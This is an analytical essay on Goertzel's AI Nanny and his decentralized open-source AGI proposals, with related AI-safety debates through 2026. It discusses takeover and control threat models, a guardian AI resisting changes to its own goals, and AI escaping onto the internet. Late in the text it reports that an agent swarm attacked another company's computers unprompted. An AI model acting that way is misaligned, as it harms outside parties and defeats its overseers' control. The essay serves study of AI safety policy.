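# The AI Nanny and Decentralized Open-Source AGI as Safety Strategies

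## Two proposals from one researcher, and the terms they rest on

Ben Goertzel, an American mathematician and AI researcher, has spent more than thirty years trying to build machines with general, human-like intelligence. He has also made two proposals for how humanity might survive such machines. In 2011 he suggested building an "AI Nanny", a limited superhuman AI that would watch over the world, hold back dangerous technology and step down after a fixed term. His other proposal, which has older roots and which he still pursues, is to develop general AI in the open and run it on a network that has no owner. The network is meant to prevent anyone from gaining the kind of power over everybody that the Nanny would have.

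Goertzel has a doctorate from Temple University and runs the SingularityNET Foundation and the OpenCog Foundation, according to Info-Tech Research Group's *Godfather of AGI on Why Big Tech Innovation Is Over*. In *Nine Predictions for AI in 2026, from the Father of AGI* (2026), he claims to have coined the term "artificial general intelligence". Info-Tech's biography also includes the weaker claim that he "helped popularize" the term, which is safer to repeat. Shapira, in *Ben Goertzel Wants to Build AGI Even FASTER*, credits him with helping to organize the research field through books, workshops and conferences. Goertzel therefore writes about the danger as a builder with a stake in one of the answers, as he admits in *Avoiding AGI Catastrophe, Part 1* (2026): "I have my own horse in the AGI race."

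Both proposals start from a worry he laid out in *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny* (2011), that as technology grows more powerful, people can do more damage with less money, education and intelligence. He asked readers to imagine a few hundred brilliant, disaffected young people with scientific training teaming up with terrorists, and to compare what they could do now with what they could do in twenty years. He thought stopping the technology was hopeless, because if the United States gave up AI, synthetic biology and nanotechnology, China and Russia would probably see an opportunity rather than an example to follow. He also thought humanity couldn't hand the problem to a benevolent superintelligence, because nobody knew how to make one whose benevolence would last. In *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (2012), his critic Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the Singularity Institute, an AI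 safety research nonprofit, listed among their points of agreement that humans are on a risky course in general.

### The terms

**Artificial general intelligence (AGI)** is an AI system able to learn and reason across the range of tasks that people can. An AGI could learn chess, then contract law, then how to run a kitchen, whereas a narrow AI, such as a chess program, works in only one field. Researchers have never agreed on a test for AGI. Goertzel and Pitt (2012), in *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, recalled a workshop at which a dozen experts tried to devise one and reached no definite conclusion. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang announced that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman said he thought so too. The AGI Society, in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026),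 objected that neither man had given a definition, a test or a threshold.

In the AGI Society's *AGI-26 Confirms Keynote Speakers and Expanded Lineup for San Francisco Conference* (2026), published four months before Astra, Goertzel asserted that serious researchers know that scaling up large language models, the text-trained neural networks behind today's chatbots, will not produce full human-level AGI. That claim is contested, and much of his second proposal depends on it, since he wants to build a different kind of system on different hardware.

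**Superintelligence** is AI far more capable than any human in nearly every field. A single such system would outdo the best mathematician, the best general and the best negotiator. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) places it beyond human-level AGI on a continuum of machine intelligence.

**Recursive self-improvement** is AI making better AI, which makes still better AI. Goertzel already sees its early stages in coding agents that help build the next, smarter generation. The idea goes back to the mathematician I.J. Good, who wrote of an "intelligence explosion" in 1965.

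**Takeoff** is the rise from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence, "hard" if it takes days or weeks and "soft" if it takes years. In *What about the Singularity*, the computer scientist Kuipers imagines a hard takeoff in which his laboratory builds a human-level AI at noon on a Friday and everybody leaves to celebrate with the computers still running. He estimates that electronics runs six to eight orders of magnitude faster than the brain. At the lower figure, a million times faster, the machine would do about 114 years of human-speed thinking in an hour, and nearly 8,000 years by nine o'clock on Monday morning. The scenario assumes that only the speed of thinking limits progress. If the machine has to wait for experiments or new chips, a soft takeoff becomes more plausible.

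The **Singularity** is the point after which superhuman intelligence drives technological change too fast and strange to foresee. Someone living just before it could not plan for the decade after it, just as a medieval farmer could not have planned for the internet. People in the field disagree about whether it has begun. IBTimes UK's *What Is the Singularity* (2026) reported in July that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, believes humanity is now in it, while Goertzel, in his 2026 post, still placed the world in the "late pre-Singularity era".

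**Friendly AI** is a term from Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known thinker of the Singularity Institute, for advanced AI that reliably acts for human benefit, even after it has modified itself. An AI that helps cure diseases but stops benefiting people after rewriting its own code would not qualify. As Goertzel and Pitt point out, nobody has specified precisely what "human benefit" means. Yudkowsky's main candidate is Coherent Extrapolated Volition, roughly the values that all people would share when at their best. Goertzel and Pitt illustrate the difficulty with a man who often wants to kill all Martians but deeply aspires to be nonviolent. Yudkowsky's approach would count the aspiration and not the urge, but someone still has to work out how a machine would distinguish them.

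### Two fears

The AI Nanny would be an AGI somewhat smarter than people, with worldwide surveillance and a large force of robots. It would prevent technologies that threatened its mission, and within 200 years it would hand control to a more intelligent AI. In the meantime, people would work out what kind of Singularity they wanted and how to bring it about safely. The reference entry on LessWrong, a discussion site, includes permanent delay among the options, but Goertzel's article treats a permanent constraint on technology as undesirable. In 2011 he most feared dangerous technology becoming available to too many people. He called his own remedy odious, but compared it to government and concluded that it might be necessary for the same reasons.

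The decentralized proposal is to write AGI as open-source software, which anyone may read and copy, and run it on many independently owned machines. The machines would coordinate through a blockchain, a shared record that no single party controls. The current version uses Hyperon as the AI framework and ASI:Chain as the blockchain. The main fear behind this proposal is that too few people will control AGI. Goertzel argues in the 2026 post that a corporation ultimately serves its shareholders and a state serves its own dominance. A superintelligence controlled by either would serve a goal other than human welfare, and outsiders would be unable to inspect it.

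He has always held both fears. In 2011 he recommended an open, international and democratic process for developing the Nanny, partly so that its makers could not slip in a secret command to obey only them. In 2026 he conceded that a small group might build a catastrophic bioweapon with an AGI a tenth as capable as the network's. Still, the two remedies conflict sharply. Worldwide surveillance was a basic part of the Nanny, but by 2026 Goertzel was using the phrase "global fascist surveillance regime" for an extreme hypothetical in which keeping AGI secret might work.

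### The order of events

Goertzel's open-source AGI project, OpenCog, predates his AI Nanny article by three years, so he did not first want a guardian and later come round to openness. He writes on his website that he co-founded OpenCog in 2008 on the basis of earlier code. The seed money came from his company Novamente and from the Singularity Institute, according to his 2010 essay *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*, which the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) also carries. In the Nanny article, he names OpenCog among the designs that could be turned into a Nanny without too much trouble, because it works from explicit goals.

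| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2008 | Goertzel and colleagues start OpenCog |
| October 2010 | Goertzel publishes the "Scary Idea" essay |
| September 2011 | Goertzel publishes the AI Nanny article |
| 2012 | Goertzel publishes a journal paper on the AI Nanny |
| February 2012 | Goertzel and Pitt publish "Nine Ways" |
| 2017 | Goertzel launches SingularityNET, a blockchain network for AI services |
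| 2024 | SingularityNET and other blockchain AI projects form the Artificial Superintelligence (ASI) Alliance |
| 2026 | Goertzel publishes the two "Avoiding AGI Catastrophe" posts, about a week apart |

Only the blockchain element came after the AI Nanny proposal; Cryptonewz (2023) dates SingularityNET's launch to 2017. The ambition behind it may be much older. In *Avoiding AGI Catastrophe, Part 2*, Goertzel writes that he has pushed for decentralized AI since the mid-1990s, and that in 2001 and 2002 he tried to combine worldwide distributed computing with strong encryption but decided the technology was not ready. This is his own recollection some twenty-five years later, but the record from 2008 is enough to show that his interest in openness predates the Nanny proposal.

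### The "Scary Idea"

In the 2010 essay, Goertzel explains why he kept building AGI when people he respected thought that success would kill everyone. He had held the title of Director of Research at the Singularity Institute, though by his account the only research he directed there was OpenCog. He wrote the essay in response to the many comments on a post about his work at the time. Some commenters hoped OpenCog would fail so that it would not kill everybody.

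He gave the name "Scary Idea" to the view behind those comments, which was that working toward advanced AGI without a design for *provably* safe AGI is highly likely to bring about an involuntary end to the human race. He complained that nobody had written the argument out clearly, so he reconstructed it himself. In his reconstruction, very few possible minds would care about humans. Human values are complex and fragile, so an AGI with roughly human values would soon drift into something with little respect for them. Once AGI reaches a certain level, a hard takeoff is fairly likely, and people would have little hope of stopping it. A hard takeoff from an unproven design will probably end in a system that does not respect humans' right to exist.

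Goertzel agreed that the conclusion follows from the premises, but he did not accept the premises. He found the claim about possible minds plausible but unproven, since great intelligence might bring some sense of connection with other beings, though he was no surer of this than of the opposite. He thought human values were fairly robust because they have changed throughout history and already take many forms. He considered a hard takeoff possible, but very unlikely before some system had obviously shown the general intelligence of a highly intelligent human, and he expected progress to that level to be gradual. He had no strong sense of the odds of a good or bad outcome if a hard takeoff involved an AGI that seemed friendly but had not been proven so.

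These replies vary in strength. Having no idea of the odds is a good reason to reject "highly likely", but not to accept "unlikely", and with extinction at stake even a moderate probability would be bad enough. The point about values is also weaker than it looks, because human values have changed among creatures who share a biology, which an AGI would not. His argument depends mostly on gradual development, with a long period in which AGIs are capable enough to learn from but too weak to do irreparable harm, so that researchers can study them and correct their mistakes. Without such a period, his whole approach is in trouble. By 2026 he was more guarded on this point, and wrote that nobody knows how fast takeoff will be.

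He also doubted that anyone could meet the Singularity Institute's standard. A proof about a real machine depends on physical theories, which physicists revise. It also needs a mathematically exact goal, and nobody knows how to define "safety" or "friendliness" that exactly. He suspected that any system with high general intelligence and realistic computing power would be somewhat unpredictable. He thought his own theoretical design, GOLEM, might lead to provable safety, but it would use far too much computation to be built. Two years later he and Pitt repeated that guarantees looked unachievable and instead offered nine ways to improve the odds. Goertzel's view has changed little since. In his newsletter, he called provably safe AGI a potentially very dangerous concept in May 2024 and published a rebuttal of Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares in October 2025.

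One of his supporting arguments has held up less well. In 2010 he named the philosopher Nick Bostrom among the knowledgeable people who did not accept the Scary Idea. In a later review, Goertzel (2015) describes Bostrom as arguing in *Superintelligence* that advanced AI could be a major existential risk, and that governments should regulate it heavily and perhaps restrict it to a small set of approved researchers. This is a weaker claim than that unproven AGI will almost surely kill everyone, but such restrictions would have made a project like OpenCog very hard to run.

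Goertzel never denied that AGI could wipe out humanity, but he thought delay would also do harm, because people die every day of diseases that AGI might cure. He worried more about "nasty humans" with early AGI than about hard takeoffs. His plan was to build modest systems first, such as artificial toddlers, robot maids and video game characters, study their ethics along with their abilities, and let humanity choose the next step based on what it learned. He listed three options: going ahead with superhuman AI, pausing, or building an "AGI Nanny" to watch over the human race.

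## What an AI Nanny is

The 2010 essay only included the "AGI Nanny" in a list of options, but eleven months later Goertzel described its components. Its general intelligence would be somewhat above the human level, "as far above humans as humans are above apes". It would draw on powerful surveillance systems covering the internet and the physical world. It would control a huge force of robots, such as service robots and teacher robots, and connect to robot factories, self-driving cars and the automation systems of homes and other buildings. Its software would contain an explicit set of goals, and it would choose the actions it calculated would best achieve them.

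Surveillance would let the Nanny find a hidden laboratory, and robots would let it shut the laboratory down without police help. It could use robot factories to replace lost robots. Its makers could specify its purpose through its explicit goals, which an emulated human brain would lack. Goertzel conceded that turning such a brain into a Nanny might be a serious problem if its designers only weakly understood how it worked.

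He listed seven goals for the makers to program in:

1. A strong inhibition against modifying its preprogrammed goals. The Nanny should not decide one day that it has better things to do.
2. A strong inhibition against rapidly modifying its general intelligence. This rules out an intelligence explosion inside the Nanny itself. The word "rapidly" leaves room for slow growth, and Goertzel sets no rate.
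3. A mandate to hand the world over, within 200 years, to an AI more intelligent than itself. He admits that the number is somewhat arbitrary.
4. A mandate to help abolish disease, involuntary death and the practical scarcity of things like food, water, housing and computers. People who want to die still may.
5. A mandate to prevent technologies that would threaten its ability to carry out its other goals. The test is whether the Nanny can still do its job, and harm to people counts only through that.
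6. A strong inhibition against actions whose results a strong majority of humans would oppose, if they knew about the action in advance.
7. A mandate to be open-minded when intelligent, thoughtful humans suggest that it may be misinterpreting its goals. Since the Nanny resists changes to the goals themselves, persuasion is the only means of correction on the list.

A strong inhibition is weaker than a prohibition, and Goertzel does not rank the goals, so the Nanny might override any one of them for the sake of the others. Surprisingly, the list also omits liberty, privacy, and the research into a good Singularity that is the whole reason for having a Nanny. The machine could do well on most of these goals even if humanity did none of that research for two centuries.

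Goertzel called the sketch highly simplified. He had in mind a fairly general class of systems, and said that a real Nanny might lack some of these features. It could still be a guardian without providing medical care, but without surveillance or robots it could only give advice. The name implies that the role is temporary, because a nanny looks after children only until they grow up.

### The 2012 paper

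Goertzel (2012) presented the idea to an academic audience in *Should humanity build a global AI nanny to delay the singularity*. The paper appeared in a *Journal of Consciousness Studies* symposium on an article by the philosopher David Chalmers, who had argued that a Singularity will probably happen unless something specific stops it.

In *The Singularity*, his reply to the commentators, Chalmers restates the argument that humans will build human-level AI, which he calls AI. That will lead to AI+, which is smarter than humans, and AI+ will lead to AI++, which is as far beyond the smartest humans as humans are beyond a mouse. He allows centuries for the first step and decades for each of the others. He qualifies every step with "absent defeaters", where a defeater is anything that keeps intelligent systems from using their capacity to create further intelligent systems. Defeaters can be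 situational, such as catastrophes and resource shortages, or motivational, such as people or machines losing interest or deciding not to build a successor.

Chalmers suggested that if no Singularity occurs in the next few centuries, motivational defeaters will be the most likely reason. Goertzel offered the Nanny as one plausible defeater of this kind. The term "motivational" fits the people who choose to build the Nanny, but surveillance and robots would restrain everyone else, including anyone who still wants to create a superintelligence, whatever their motives.

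The paper allows for a Nanny that prevents the Singularity "eternally" as well as one that delays it until humanity understands it better. A permanent Nanny would not need the mandate to hand over control, and in 2011 Goertzel had rejected permanent constraints on technology as undesirable. The two positions are compatible, since a permanent Nanny could explain why a Singularity never happened even if building one were a bad idea. A temporary Nanny would explain the absence of a Singularity over the next few centuries almost as well, because it could delay one for two centuries.

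### How it differs from similar ideas

A Friendly superintelligence would have no limit on its intelligence and, if its goals stayed stable, could take humanity straight into a Singularity. The AI Nanny's makers would limit its intelligence and delay the Singularity, so they would not have to decide beforehand what a good Singularity looks like. The two differ in this limit and delay, not in benevolence, since the Nanny also has a mandate to end disease and scarcity.

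*Global Solutions vs. Local Solutions for the AI Safety Problem* (Turchin, Denkenberger and Green, 2019) grades the possible outcomes in a way that fits this contrast. It associates the Nanny with "Better now", in which civilization keeps almost its present form but has less disease and crime and more material goods. It ranks "Infinite good" higher, as an outcome that only a benevolent superintelligence could bring about. GreaterWrong's wiki summary, *Nanny AI*, makes the contrast less clear by including "humanity's extrapolated desires" in its version of the goals. That phrase recalls Yudkowsky's theory of Friendliness, whereas Goertzel's 2011 list refers only to what people would oppose if they knew of it.

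Yudkowsky's own early idea of a "Sysop", short for system operator, is closer to the AI Nanny. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* describes a Friendly AI becoming the underlying operating system for the Solar System. He reasoned that if every advanced AI founded its own independent community, one would eventually turn out to be an aggressor. Another might torture trillions of victims behind defences that nobody could break. The Sysop would prevent both while otherwise not interfering. In his example, a man may do whatever he likes with the matter he controls, but if he tries to turn it into a laser pointed at your house, he gets an "illegal operation" error.

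The AI Nanny and Yudkowsky's Sysop would both watch everyone and step in when necessary, but the Sysop would have no fixed term and would come after the leap to superintelligence, which Yudkowsky thought a Friendly AI should make at maximum speed. He wanted the Friendly AI, not its programmers, to decide from the likely consequences whether there should be a Sysop at all, whereas the developers of Goertzel's Nanny would program in its role as guardian from the start. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) updated his account of what a Friendly AI should aim at.

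*What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. Its powers include preventing any threat to its own existence and supremacy. A democratic world government, a tyranny or a dominant AI could all meet this definition, which doesn't specify the agency's intelligence or goals. A working Nanny would be a singleton. National governments might continue under it, much as town councils do under national governments, but it would have final authority until the handover.

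An AI that only answers questions could be as intelligent as the Nanny and receive the same surveillance data. It would lack the robots and the authority to use them, so somebody would have to read its answer and act on it. Turchin and colleagues discuss a similar scheme from the engineer Eric Drexler, Comprehensive AI Services, in which many narrow but superhumanly capable tools do the work and none has goals of its own. They think such tools could provide the surveillance needed to stop rogue AIs. They also repeat a warning from the writer Gwern that tools become more efficient when they can act by themselves, so a collection of tools might turn into an agent. The owners of a question-answering AI could gradually make it an agent if they grew tired of approving each recommendation and let it carry them out.

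A treaty could forbid everything that the Nanny would forbid, and it would not necessarily be gentler. Turchin and colleagues describe a United Nations agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency, with inspections backed by sanctions or military force. They add that it would need much tighter and faster controls than the nuclear agency and would amount to a world government for containing AI. Under a treaty, however, human officials would interpret the rules, and other people could replace those officials or change the rules, whereas the Nanny would interpret its own goals and resist changes to them.

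### Global solutions and smaller Nannies

Turchin and colleagues call a safety measure local if it affects one AI and global if it covers every AI on Earth. Giving an AI good values or confining it is a local measure. The distinction matters because a laboratory could make its own AI perfectly safe and still leave everyone exposed to unsafe AI built elsewhere. Turchin and colleagues sort global solutions into four groups, mainly by how many AI systems will eventually exist.

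| Group | How it prevents a dangerous AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | Nobody builds advanced AI | A worldwide ban, or closing the world's chip factories, which they put at about 200 |
| One AI | The first powerful AI stops others from appearing | Goertzel's AI Nanny |
| Net of AIs | Many AIs watch and restrain one another | AI police that act against any rogue system |
| Humans inside AI | People become part of the AI systems | Brain implants, or human minds copied into computers |

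Turchin and colleagues expect a Nanny to come from a collective effort, such as an "AI CERN" named after the European physics laboratory. They also place SingularityNET in their one-AI group, as an example of AI spread so widely that it has no central agent. Goertzel's two seemingly opposite proposals therefore fall into the same class. Turchin and colleagues suggest that an open network of AI teams might evolve toward a Nanny made up of many distributed nodes. That is speculation, but a network able to stop every dangerous AI on Earth would have to do most of a Nanny's work, because it would need to look for those AIs and act on what it found.

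They also describe four levels of Nanny. The simplest is a distributed surveillance system with little intelligence that enforces a ban on self-improving AI. At the second level, an international project builds an AI that relies more on extensive knowledge and models than on flexible reasoning. Another possibility at this level is an "AI king", a human mind copied into a computer, where it thinks faster than any living person. Its main task is to prevent other AIs. The third level is an AI police force of many narrow systems. The fourth is Goertzel's Nanny, which they regard as a form of superintelligence with the same control problems as any other.

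They argue that a weaker Nanny could be fairly safe. If its makers built it from many opaque neural networks, it would have trouble improving itself, and its enormous size would keep it from escaping onto the internet. But opacity is a doubtful safeguard, because it would also make the Nanny harder for people to inspect.

*Narrow AI Nanny* (2018) also objects that Goertzel's AI Nanny would still be superintelligent and hard to control, and proposes using only narrow AI instead. The intelligence services of a nuclear superpower would first use narrow AI to gain a decisive strategic advantage. They would then set up AI police to predict and prevent attacks by terrorists and other dangerous people. The paper cites China's system for preventing ordinary crime as a more limited precedent. Narrow AI would be less likely to outwit its owners, but the plan would give control of the planet to intelligence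 services that most of the world wouldn't trust, without the open, international process Goertzel wanted.

With these variants, "Nanny" becomes a very broad term. The AI police could just as well be grouped with the nets of AIs, and the uploaded king with the humans inside AI. Using a surveillance system to enforce a ban is close to having no advanced AI at all. Turchin and colleagues use "Nanny" for any system that prevents dangerous AI. Goertzel's Nanny would also work to abolish disease and scarcity, and would eventually hand over power.

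### Hard cases

The 2012 paper calls the Nanny "mildly superhuman", which is defensible on Chalmers's scale. The gap between humans and apes is smaller than that between humans and mice, so the Nanny falls short of AI++, and Chalmers classes it as AI+. *Introduction* (Awret, 2012), which opens the same journal issue, sets a higher bar for AI++ by comparing humans with ants.

A machine that outclassed people as they outclass apes would count as a superintelligence, so "mildly" is the wrong word for its advantage over people. Apes cannot understand the plans that humans make for their forests, let alone object to them. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* treats even the step from human to slightly superhuman as being as large as the one from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens*.

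Goertzel needs the gap in intelligence between the Nanny and humans to be large for some purposes and small for others. When critics asked how the Nanny would notice somebody building a smarter machine, he told them to imagine a highly intelligent person supervising a room full of chimps, which is easy because the chimps are so far behind. But the Nanny is also required to listen to thoughtful humans who think it has misinterpreted its goals, and chimps couldn't give their supervisor that kind of advice. If the gap were smaller, human advice would be more useful, but secret labs would be harder to detect.

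Chalmers points out that a Nanny is much harder to build than an ordinary AI of the same intelligence. He therefore expects that by the time a Nanny exists at one level of intelligence, an ordinary AI will exist at the next level and make it obsolete. A worldwide project with far more resources than any rival might avoid this, though he doubts that such coordination is feasible. His objection assumes that rivals keep pace until the Nanny is ready. If they do, no fixed level of intelligence is enough to make a machine a Nanny, because it must also be more intelligent than every other machine.

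Suppose a laboratory is studying a virus, and its results could yield either a vaccine or a weapon. The Nanny's mandate to abolish disease favours the work, but its mandate against threatening technologies counts against it, since a man-made epidemic would set back its other goals. The Nanny would have to calculate which course served all its goals best, and it would have better options than a ban. It could watch every experiment, have robots carry out the dangerous steps, and release the vaccine while keeping the method secret. The futurist Ray Kurzweil has proposed a similar approach called "fine-grained relinquishment", in which humanity gives up only the dangerous parts of a technology. Goertzel doubted that slow-moving regulators could enforce this without some form of AI Nanny.

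The researchers would still know what they had learned. The Nanny could watch them for the rest of their lives, and its goals don't directly specify when surveillance becomes excessive. A laboratory working on Friendly AI would be a harder case. Its research could produce the safe superintelligence that the delay is meant to allow time for, or a rival that overthrows the Nanny. Early experiments might not show which, so a cautious Nanny would stop the research it was meant to protect.

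The goal about majorities involves no vote, although it resembles a democratic check. The Nanny would predict what people would think if they knew about an action, and could then act without telling them. Goertzel does not say how large a "strong" majority is. If it is two thirds, the rule would not prevent an action that 60 percent of humanity would oppose. It also would not protect a country of 50 million people from an action that would horrify all of them if the rest of the world didn't mind, because they make up less than 1 percent of humanity.

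Ill-informed opinion causes the opposite problem. Suppose most people falsely believe that a new vaccine causes infertility. They would oppose a plan to distribute it if they heard of one, so the rule, taken literally, counts against a campaign that could save millions of lives. The makers could tell the Nanny to consider what people would think if they also understood the facts, but working that out is close to the problem of extrapolated volition that Goertzel hoped to leave for later. Alternatively, the Nanny could first use its teacher robots to correct the false belief. But if it is allowed to change people's minds before it predicts what they would oppose, their opinions will not restrain it much, unless a strong majority would also oppose the teaching.

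## The argument for building an AI Nanny

In 2011, Goertzel concluded somewhat reluctantly from five premises that trying to build an AI Nanny is probably a good idea. He classed four of the premises as empirical claims about how the world works and one as a normative judgement about what is desirable.

1. *Empirical.* Halting the exponential advance of technology is impracticable, even for people who want to.
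2. *Empirical.* As technology advances, individuals and groups can do more damage with less intelligence and fewer resources.
3. *Empirical.* People will increasingly lack the ability to monitor technology around the world and prevent radically dangerous events.
4. *Empirical.* An AI Nanny is a significantly easier technical problem than an AI with a predictably high chance of starting a good Singularity.
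5. *Normative.* A permanent or very long constraint on new technology is undesirable.

The argument works by elimination. If technology keeps getting more dangerous and harder to monitor, carrying on as before is reckless. Nobody can stop technological development, a Friendly superintelligence is too hard to build in time, and a permanent ban would lose the benefits, so the remaining option is a temporary guardian. Goertzel did not claim to be certain of the empirical premises, but he thought they were all likely. Premise 4 depends on how hard it is to control a machine smarter than people, and it needs separate treatment.

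### Bans on AGI

A Nanny would itself hold technology back, so premise 1 has to mean that people cannot do this with ordinary laws and treaties. Goertzel and Pitt argued this in detail for AGI in 2012, considering separately the periods before and after an "AGI Sputnik moment". The term refers to an achievement that convinces the public and politicians that useful human-level AGI is a real prospect in the short to medium term. It comes from the Soviet satellite that shocked Americans in 1957.

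Before such a moment, Goertzel and Pitt argued, a government would not know what to ban. Researchers have no agreed test that separates early AGI from narrow AI, and narrow AI is valuable and nearly always harmless. Officials would have to decide how intelligent a call-centre chatbot or a house-cleaning robot may be, and then enforce the rule. Goertzel and Pitt asked how anyone would stop a hedge fund programmer from replacing government-sanctioned linear regression with better machine learning, or hackers from adding characters to video games that are smarter than the law allows. Any country that slowed down would also give others a reason to speed up and take the profits.

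After a Sputnik moment, everybody would see both the danger and the value of AGI, and diplomats would be negotiating slowly in the middle of a technological breakthrough. Treaties on nuclear weapons have only partly worked, even though nuclear tests have physical effects that other countries can detect from far away. A secret AI project would be much harder to detect. Goertzel and Pitt thought that a ban some countries broke could be worse than no ban, because it would shift the work to "rogue nations" that might care less about ethics. They thought governments might have time to set up a system of treaties only if a severe technical bottleneck held up progress after the Sputnik moment.

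They admitted that governments had slowed down nuclear power. But nuclear power is a single industry with relatively modest economic benefits and immediate risks, and everyone knows what counts as a reactor. AI differed on all of these points in 2012, though by 2026 its risks looked much less speculative.

### The slowdown debate of 2026

Parekh (2026) recounts in *'All Together Now' in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon's 'Blip 3.0'* that in June 2026 the US government pulled Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days and then restricted access to OpenAI's. Goertzel and Pitt had called it "remote and absurd" that a modern government would try to hold back the AI already in use. A government can act quickly to stop the sale of AI models, but keeping a model off the market does not by itself stop anyone from developing the next one.

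The companies restrained themselves as well. OpenAI paused training on GPT-6 Astra for just over two weeks before beginning its release, according to The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?*. A letter about "pacing" AI development had come out at the end of July, according to a guest on ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), called in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for the whole industry to improve its models more slowly.

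He gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second was that in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the computers of Hugging Face, another AI company, without being asked. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over the entire internet. His plan had three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators the access of an employee, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian states. He stressed that pacing AI progress does not mean halting it.

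The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the idea within days, but the American and Chinese governments, the two that mattered most, did not. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that President Trump refused, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". Critics in Beijing dismissed the essay as a "Cold War playbook". Goertzel and Pitt had expected governments to respond roughly this way after a Sputnik moment, but they had not considered that the leading developers might ask for limits.

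Goertzel answered Amodei two days later in *The Depth-Psychology of Dario's Precalculatedly Abortive "AI Slowdown"* (Goertzel, 2026). He finds much of what the worried insiders have been saying reasonable, including that the industry is proceeding without adequate care and that the risks are real. But he thinks their sincere worry is mixed with "crass self-interest" and a kind of elitism. He argues that evolution gave humans both selfish and group-serving motives, that life among millions of strangers put the two further out of balance, and that people now tell themselves flattering stories about how well they manage the conflict. On this view, Amodei may believe every word he writes without knowing his own motives. Goertzel includes himself, reporting that grandiosity has got the better of him more than once. He concludes that the problem is less about getting AGI into the right hands than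 about dynamics present in everyone.

This is an incomplete case against slowing down, because a slowdown may be wise even if a company asks for it out of self-interest. The theory gives a better reason to doubt that rivals would keep a voluntary promise once it became expensive. It is also a problem for the Nanny, whose makers would be as prone to self-deception as Amodei.

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model until at least January, according to Lotz's *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (2026). La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* reports that Anthropic also began waiting 14 days before using each new model to research its successor's capabilities. Smaller research runs continued during the delay. A few hours after Amodei's announcement, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of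 OpenAI proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than humans a superintelligence could become, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). These limits resemble the ceiling on the Nanny's intelligence but would apply to everyone's machines. In Congress, Representative Yassamin Ansari called for an urgent pause in advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*.

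These delays are small. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimated their effect with a model built by his group, the AI Futures Project. Anthropic's training delay of about six weeks would delay dangerous capabilities by a median of two or three days, because other research goes on, though he thinks the model slightly underestimates this delay. The 14-day wait, if Anthropic kept to it throughout takeoff, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks. Amodei also wants a law imposing a wait of 60 to 90 days, and Lifland expects that to add a delay of about two months. He calls the uncertainty high, but even delays several times as long would be far shorter than the pause Goertzel had in mind.

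### A pause by agreement

A better objection to premise 1 is that nobody has seriously tried to stop. Lifland thinks the United States should pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. American companies should resume only if that failed and China seemed determined to race, and then as slowly as they could without losing. He believes making the risk very small will take many years of slower progress. America's lead over China is much shorter than that, so he thinks an agreement is probably necessary. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported a similar plan in July, under which the United States and China would verify each other's slowdown, and progress that might otherwise take one year would take perhaps a decade.

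Amodei (2026), *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, disagrees, calling stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states might get there first, the benefits are great, and he believes safe AI is possible. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that this conflates feasibility with desirability, and asks whether Amodei would favour an indefinite pause if every relevant party joined it. The complaint applies to much of this debate. Feasibility is an empirical matter that belongs to premise 1, while desirability is a matter of values that belongs to premise 5. Someone who thinks a pause undesirable has less reason to find out whether it is feasible.

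Goertzel's best reply is that compliance may be hard to verify. In his 2026 post on avoiding catastrophe, he argues that countries can check one another only if advanced AI needs huge training runs on hardware that is easy to identify. If AGI can run on networks of ordinary computers, inspectors have no large installation to watch. He adds that nuclear weapons never had the economic value of AI, so a rich country would be asking poorer ones to give up a technology that was visibly making them better off. Anthropic has conceded that arms-control regimes took decades to build and that "we don't have that long".

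Goertzel's point about hardware depends on how much computing power advanced AI needs. Today's leading models need enormous computing facilities, and while that remains true, treaty inspectors have sites to inspect. Goertzel is trying to end this dependence with Hyperon, so the success of projects like his is one of the main threats to a verified pause. If dangerous AI could run anywhere, the Nanny would also have to look everywhere, which would require far more intrusive surveillance than inspecting a few hundred large sites.

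Premise 1 supports building a Nanny only if safety work will take longer than any human agreement could last. It is very plausible that no government can stop technology for good, but in September Amodei thought that an extra year or two, well spent on safety research, could greatly reduce the risk. He had seen little sense in a pause in 2023, when models were too weak to be worth studying for this purpose, but he thinks current models are extremely useful for it. If he is right, ordinary regulation might provide enough time, and a Nanny would be unnecessary. If Lifland is right that the work will take many years, a treaty might still be enough.

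### Cheaper destruction and weaker monitoring

Premises 2 and 3 are linked, because cheap means of destruction matter most when nobody can see who is using them. Goertzel stated both as trends. In 2019, Nick Bostrom published a more careful version of the same worry, the vulnerable world hypothesis.

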